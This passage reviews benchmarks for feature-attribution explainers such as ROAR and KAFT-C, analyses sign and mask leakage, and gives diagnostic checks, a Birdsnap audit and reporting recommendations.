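Cai and colleagues applied KAFT-C to seven rankings on ImageNet. Besides the explainers described earlier, they included Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, and smoothed Integrated Gradients, which adds random noise to the points between the baseline and the image. The table gives accuracy in percent after keeping the highest-scored pixels. Accuracy on clean images is 76.13% for ResNet-50 and 81.47% for the transformer SwinT.

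| Ranking | ResNet-50, 50% removed | ResNet-50, 90% removed | SwinT, 50% removed | SwinT, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11 | 12.98 | 45.39 | 8.01 |
| Raw gradient | 32.43 | 13.06 | 43.26 | 7.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 31.85 | 18.08 | 42.01 | 27.32 |
| Gradient × Input | 43.40 | 15.60 | 50.33 | 9.17 |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.13 | 24.74 | 52.03 | 9.92 |
| Expected Gradients | 49.02 | 22.10 | 65.30 | 19.38 |
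| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 56.09 | 35.61 | 68.54 | 42.92 |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients is clearly best on both networks, but the ranking of the other methods depends on how many pixels are removed. On SwinT, SmoothGrad is worse than random with half the pixels removed and more than three times as accurate as random with 90% removed. A test at a single level could therefore rank it above or below random.

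With 90% of the pixels removed, plain Integrated Gradients is nearly twice as accurate as random on ResNet-50 but less than two points above random on SwinT. Cai and colleagues call this a performance collapse and describe the Integrated Gradients curves on SwinT as nearly indistinguishable from random. That description is somewhat too harsh for the keep test, where Integrated Gradients beats random at every level and by 6.6 points at 50%. It fits magnitude-first removal better, where Integrated Gradients is slightly worse than random at several levels.

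They offer two explanations for the collapse. One is saturation. Much of the line from the baseline to the image may run through a region where the output hardly changes, so uninformative gradients dominate the average. The similar results of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, which uses the gradient at only one point, are consistent with saturation. An evaluator could test this explanation by checking whether the scores sum to the difference in output between the image and the baseline. The scores will not sum to this difference if the calculation has missed a short, steep stretch of the line.

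The other explanation is cancellation between features, as in the earlier example (x₁ − x₂)². Cai and colleagues suggest that smoothed Integrated Gradients recovers its performance because noise reveals such interactions, but their own example doesn't support this. Adding independent noise e₁ and e₂ to the two features changes the slope for x₁ from zero to 2(e₁ − e₂), which averages to zero over many draws. Smoothed Integrated Gradients would therefore still give both features a score close to 0. Noise clearly helps on SwinT, since SmoothGrad also does well there at high removal rates, but it isn't clear why.

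### Is Integrated Gradients supposed to win?

Based on theory, Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to rank first among the explainers. They treat ROAR's failure to produce the order they expected as a sign of distortion, and the success of KEAR, KAFT and KAFT-C as a sign that these tests work. This reasoning risks being circular, because if a test counts as valid for ranking Integrated Gradients first, its results can't also be evidence that Integrated Gradients is the best explainer.

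On SwinT, KAFT-C ranked SmoothGrad far above Integrated Gradients at 90% removal, contrary to the expected order, and this time Cai and colleagues concluded that the explainer had failed. They may be right, but by the standard they applied to ROAR, the result could equally be evidence against KAFT-C.

Their case against ROAR doesn't depend entirely on this argument, because sign leakage follows from the removal order whichever explainer is best. But the expected order is a doubtful yardstick, as Madsen and colleagues' results with Recursive ROAR illustrate. In the next table, 100% means performance falls immediately to its level with every word masked, 0% means no better than random removal, and negative values mean worse. LSTM is an older type of language network.

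| Task | LSTM, raw gradient | LSTM, Integrated Gradients | RoBERTa, raw gradient | RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in health records | 57.4% | 11.4% | 57.9% | 26.1% |
| Film reviews | 3.1% | 32.5% | 25.4% | 35.1% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 18.7% | −13.9% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Questions that require three facts | 73.0% | 25.9% | 34.0% | −27.9% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the best explainer depends on the task and the model, and that Integrated Gradients rarely justifies its extra computation. Their comparison may be biased against Integrated Gradients, though. They combine the gradients for each word into a norm, which is never negative, whereas their Integrated Gradients scores are signed. If they ranked these scores from highest to lowest, sign leakage could have lowered the results of Integrated Gradients but not those of the raw gradient.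 Recursion would limit this effect but might not remove it. The table therefore weakens the case for the expected order but doesn't establish a different one.

### Testing the tests with damaged explanations

To avoid having to decide which explainer is best, Zheng and colleagues take one explainer's scores and replace more and more of them with noise, in steps from 0% to 100%. A valid test should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table shows how well three tests did this for a ResNet when they removed the highest-scored pixels. A correlation of 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse.

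| Scores before damage | Original network | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared SmoothGrad, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Squared SmoothGrad, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |

ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM versions on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's poor results to information leakage and possibly to incomplete training. Sign leakage is an unlikely cause because their framework assumes scores that are never negative. Mask leakage is more plausible, since removing the pixels that an undamaged Grad-CAM map scores highest leaves a compact gap whose position may reveal the class, and adding noise to the map breaks up that gap.

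When Zheng and colleagues kept the highest-scored pixels instead, all three tests recovered the correct order in all four cases. This supports Cai and colleagues' preference for keeping pixels over removing them, without assuming that Integrated Gradients is best. It does not prove that the keep test is free of leakage, because noise also destroys any class information the selection contains.

Selbæk and Hammer used the same approach on tabular data and found that two common measures of explanation quality, complexity and sparseness, ranked a damaged explanation above an intact one. Damaging an explanation this way gives a known order of quality only if the original was good, since adding noise to a worthless ranking doesn't make it worse. Zheng and colleagues' experiments also don't test whether the signs are right, because F-Fidelity can rank a signed explainer's features only after their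 signs are discarded.

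## Checking a finished evaluation for leakage

Someone who has run ROAR, or is reviewing a paper that used it, can test the result for leakage with the five checks below, listed roughly in order of increasing computation. The first two need only saved scores, predictions and accuracies, the third needs one small extra classifier, and the last two need more retraining. None proves a leak on its own, because each warning sign can have a harmless cause.

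### 1. Count the negative scores that survive

At each removal level, the evaluator computes the share of surviving features with strongly negative scores, using a fixed threshold such as a tenth of the largest magnitude in the same input. The table shows these shares for the earlier example of 1,000 pixels, assuming that the 300 positive and 300 negative scores have similar magnitudes.

| Pixels removed | Highest-first | Magnitude-first | Random |
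|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 28% | 30% |
| 50% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

Sign leakage is possible at levels where the share is well above the value in the random column, and unlikely where the share is near zero. A high share does not show that the surviving features reveal the class. With raw gradients, for instance, many of them may be empty background.

For tabular data, a more direct check is to count how often each feature survives removal in each class. In the three-class example, the shape w survives highest-first removal in every A image and in no C image. This count works less well for photographs, where the same part of an object appears in different positions.

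### 2. Compare with the original model

If the retrained network is clearly more accurate than networks trained on the clean data, the scores have probably leaked the true label. The usual reason is that the evaluator explained the true class of the test images.

The new network may also have learned better. Jethani and colleagues point out that when data is limited, learning from fewer features may be easier. In ROAR, random removal can measure this effect, since a random mask cannot leak anything. If accuracy after random removal also rises above the clean accuracy, a similar rise for an explainer is not a sign of leakage.

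Checking whether the retrained network's accuracy exceeds the clean accuracy misses most leaks. None of the accuracies Hooker and colleagues list for their three datasets does, though some look suspicious for other reasons. If the scores explain the predicted class, a retrained network that recovers this class from the altered images can only match the original network's accuracy.

Comparing the two networks' mistakes can reveal whether the retrained network has copied the original's predictions. Suppose the original network labels a particular crow a raven, and the retrained network does the same. If they share such mistakes much more often than two networks trained separately on clean photographs do, the altered images probably contain the original network's prediction.

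### 3. Train a classifier on the masks

The evaluator saves each mask as a black-and-white image and trains a classifier on these images alone. Accuracy above chance means that the removed positions contain information about the class.

Masks can be informative even when the explainer is excellent, because a mask that exactly covers a duck has the shape of a duck. Informative masks also don't prove that the retrained network uses them. On CIFAR-10, a less visible filler lowered retrained accuracy only modestly, although the masks alone were highly informative. An evaluator who finds informative masks should therefore repeat the retraining with a better filler and a matching random baseline.

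Uninformative masks do not rule out a leak either. In the earlier example from Puli and colleagues, c determines whether the explanation shows a or b, so the mask reveals only c. Because c is unrelated to the label, a classifier trained on the masks would be right half the time, but a network retrained on the visible features still reaches 90% accuracy.

A network trained once on random masks would reach 70% here, and the 20-point difference shows the leak. On real images, part of such a difference may arise because the random-mask network has to handle every kind of mask, so it fits each one less well.

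### 4. Reverse the order of removal

The evaluator now removes features in the opposite order, leaving the same number, and retrains. This amounts to running KEAR alongside ROAR. If accuracy is far above the random line in both tests, both ends of the ranking contain class information. Sign leakage and mask leakage can each cause this, as can redundancy if the scores are large on the object and near zero elsewhere.

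Cai and colleagues recommend reading the two tests together. They suggest that if the most negative features turn out to be more useful than the most positive ones, the explainer may have assigned the signs wrongly.

If the negative end scores better than the positive end, incorrect signs are a reasonable first suspicion for Integrated Gradients but a weaker one for raw gradients and SmoothGrad, whose signs have a different meaning. Even with correct signs, the negative end can score better if it leaks more information.

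The results of Hooker and colleagues show that this comparison may settle little. They tested six signed explainers on both Birdsnap and Food-101, giving twelve comparisons with a tenth of the pixels left. The positive end won eleven of them, but never by more than 5.2 points. The negative end won the other, SmoothGrad on Birdsnap, by 0.4 points, or about nine of the 2,443 test images.

### 5. Rank by magnitude

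For the last check, the evaluator ranks features by the absolute values of their scores and changes nothing else. If accuracy was above the random line with signed scores and falls to or below that line with absolute values, the negative features probably caused the higher accuracy.

The drop could also come from more compact holes. A compact random baseline, as suggested earlier, helps to separate the two causes.

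If accuracy doesn't drop, the evaluator can't yet rule out sign leakage. A visible filler may be hiding the improvement, as the grey boxes did in the three-class example.

### An audit of the Birdsnap results

The published Birdsnap accuracies are enough for part of such an audit. Smoothed Integrated Gradients here means the signed average of 15 maps, each computed for a noisy copy of the photograph. Both columns show percent accuracy with a tenth of the pixels left. Accuracy with the full photographs is 66.65%.

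| Ranking | Top 10% kept | Top 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.24 | 38.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 62.64 | 60.30 |
| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 65.36 | 64.54 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on Integrated Gradients | 55.89 | 14.93 |

With smoothed Integrated Gradients, the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked tenths of pixels do not overlap, yet retraining on either gives almost the same accuracy as retraining on whole photographs. The two accuracies differ by 0.82 points, less than the 0.88-point difference between the two random results, which should be equal. The audit therefore provides no evidence that the signs are right or wrong.

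Ordinary redundancy seems too weak to explain this. Training on the lowest-ranked tenth of the pixels gives higher accuracy than training on a random nine tenths, which gives 60.11%. Scattered grey holes may make training harder, which could account for some of the difference. But it would be surprising if a tenth of the pixels contained more information about the species than nine tenths, unless the selection itself added information.

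Sign leakage is plausible because the ranking is signed, so the lowest tenth should consist mostly of strongly negative pixels. Mask leakage is also plausible, because the filler is the easily recognised average colour and the masks that gave almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from this same combination of explainers.

The accuracies at lower removal levels are also suspicious. Between 10% and 70% removal, they stay between 66.11% and 66.65%, while random removal lowers accuracy from 60.11% to 46.45%. This is roughly what would happen if the scores explained the predicted class and the retrained networks had learned to identify that class from the altered photographs. Comparing the networks' mistakes would test this explanation. It fits the ImageNet results less well, because no ranking there gave more than 74% accuracy, compared with 76.68% on clean images.

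To separate the two leaks, an evaluator could first repeat the 90% removal with the same signed ranking and a well-hidden filler. If accuracy falls close to the new random line, the high accuracy required the visible mask. If accuracy stays high, the evaluator could then rank by magnitude. The table shows the results expected from each cause, assuming the magnitude masks reveal the class about as well as the signed ones.

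| Cause | Signed, hidden filler | Magnitude, average colour | Magnitude, hidden filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask leakage alone | falls | stays high | falls |
| Sign leakage alone | stays high | falls | falls |
| Each sufficient alone | stays high | stays high | falls |

Redundancy between the two ends of the ranking would produce the same pattern as sign leakage. A network trained on random masks can help tell the two apart, provided its training included images with 90% of the pixels missing. If it also reaches about 65% accuracy on the lowest-ranked tenth of pixels, those pixels identify the species by themselves. If it does much worse, the retrained network probably relied on how the pixels were selected.

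Squared SmoothGrad's results look much better. Keeping its top tenth of pixels puts accuracy 19 points above a random ranking, and removing its top 90% puts accuracy 23 points below. Removing only the top tenth lowers accuracy to 40.85%, compared with 66.11% for the signed ranking, so the rest of the photograph can't easily replace those pixels.

Sign leakage cannot affect the scores of squared SmoothGrad, but the shape of the removed regions can. Song and colleagues lowered accuracy even further by removing random rectangles from bird photographs, so the 14.93% is weak evidence that the explainer found the right pixels. The 55.89% from the keep test is better evidence, because selecting a compact region probably lowers accuracy in that test, though a visible mask could have raised this figure too. Skipping the retraining would not remove the shape bias, since Song and colleagues also found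 it in ROAD, which does not retrain the model.

### What to publish with a result

A reader can judge these possibilities only if the evaluation states the following:

- Which output the scores explain (logit or probability) and for which class (true, predicted or fixed), separately for training and test images.
- Whether the ranking uses signed or absolute scores, and whether the evaluator took absolute values before or after combining colour channels and noisy copies.
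- The order of removal. "Most relevant first" is too ambiguous.
- The filler, including any added noise, and whether it matches the explainer's baseline.
- The amount of retraining, meaning which layers, from which starting weights, on how much data and for how many epochs.
- The accuracy at every removal level. Kim and colleagues summarise their ROAR curves by the area underneath, but sign leakage tends to grow with the level, and an average can hide that.
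- The number of random seeds, the variation between them and the size of the test set. With Birdsnap's 2,443 test images, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about one point, however many networks the evaluator trains.
- A random baseline with the same filler, levels and retraining.

Leakage also depends on whether each input has its own ranking. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests explainers on tables of income and credit data. It averages the scores over all training examples and removes the same columns from every row, so the choice of columns cannot reveal a row's class. It replaces the removed values with their training mean and retrains at five removal levels from 5% to 50%. If the scores keep their signs, however, a column's positive and negative scores can cancel out in the average.

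### Toolkit defaults

Quantus, the evaluation toolkit, doesn't take absolute values of attribution scores by default in its Pixel-Flipping test, which replaces pixels with black and records the model's output. The same is true of its Region Perturbation and ROAD tests. Sign leakage doesn't distort these tests because they use the original model, but it becomes a problem when an evaluator uses the same signed ranking for ROAR.

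Explainer libraries can have the opposite default. Captum, a widely used library for PyTorch models, returns the absolute value of raw gradients unless the user turns this off. The example code in Quantus' *Getting Started* computes raw gradients this way but keeps the signs of Integrated Gradients. In a highest-first ROAR test of these two sets of scores, sign leakage could harm only Integrated Gradients, and the raw gradient might score better for that reason alone.

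The example code also computes attributions for the true labels of the test images. Anyone who reuses it for a retraining test should switch to predicted labels first.

The guide warns that the choice between signed and unsigned scores can significantly change the results. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* warns that taking absolute values may destroy or skew information in an explanation. Both warnings are correct, but neither mentions that keeping the signs can distort a test with retraining.

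### The 2026 reporting checklist

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item reporting checklist, which is not an agreed standard. It covers several of the points above. They ask authors to state the model output, the unit that counts as a feature, the explainer's baseline, and the random seeds. They also ask whether scores are signed or absolute-valued, but they treat this as one of several processing steps "before visualization". Neither of their two worked examples includes this information, although one uses Integrated Gradients on an image classifier.

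They accept a ROAR or KAR result as evidence of faithfulness and recommend Quantus for computing such measures. The only limitation they list for the two retraining tests is the large amount of computation they need. They specify an order by magnitude for tests that insert or delete pixels without retraining. For ROAR, they write only that the evaluator masks the "top-k%" of features, which leaves unclear whether a strongly negative feature is masked first or last.

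An author could therefore complete all ten items and still publish a ROAR result distorted by sign leakage, with nothing in the paper to alert the reader. The item on faithfulness measures is the natural place to ask for the order of removal, the filler and a keep-test result at the same levels.
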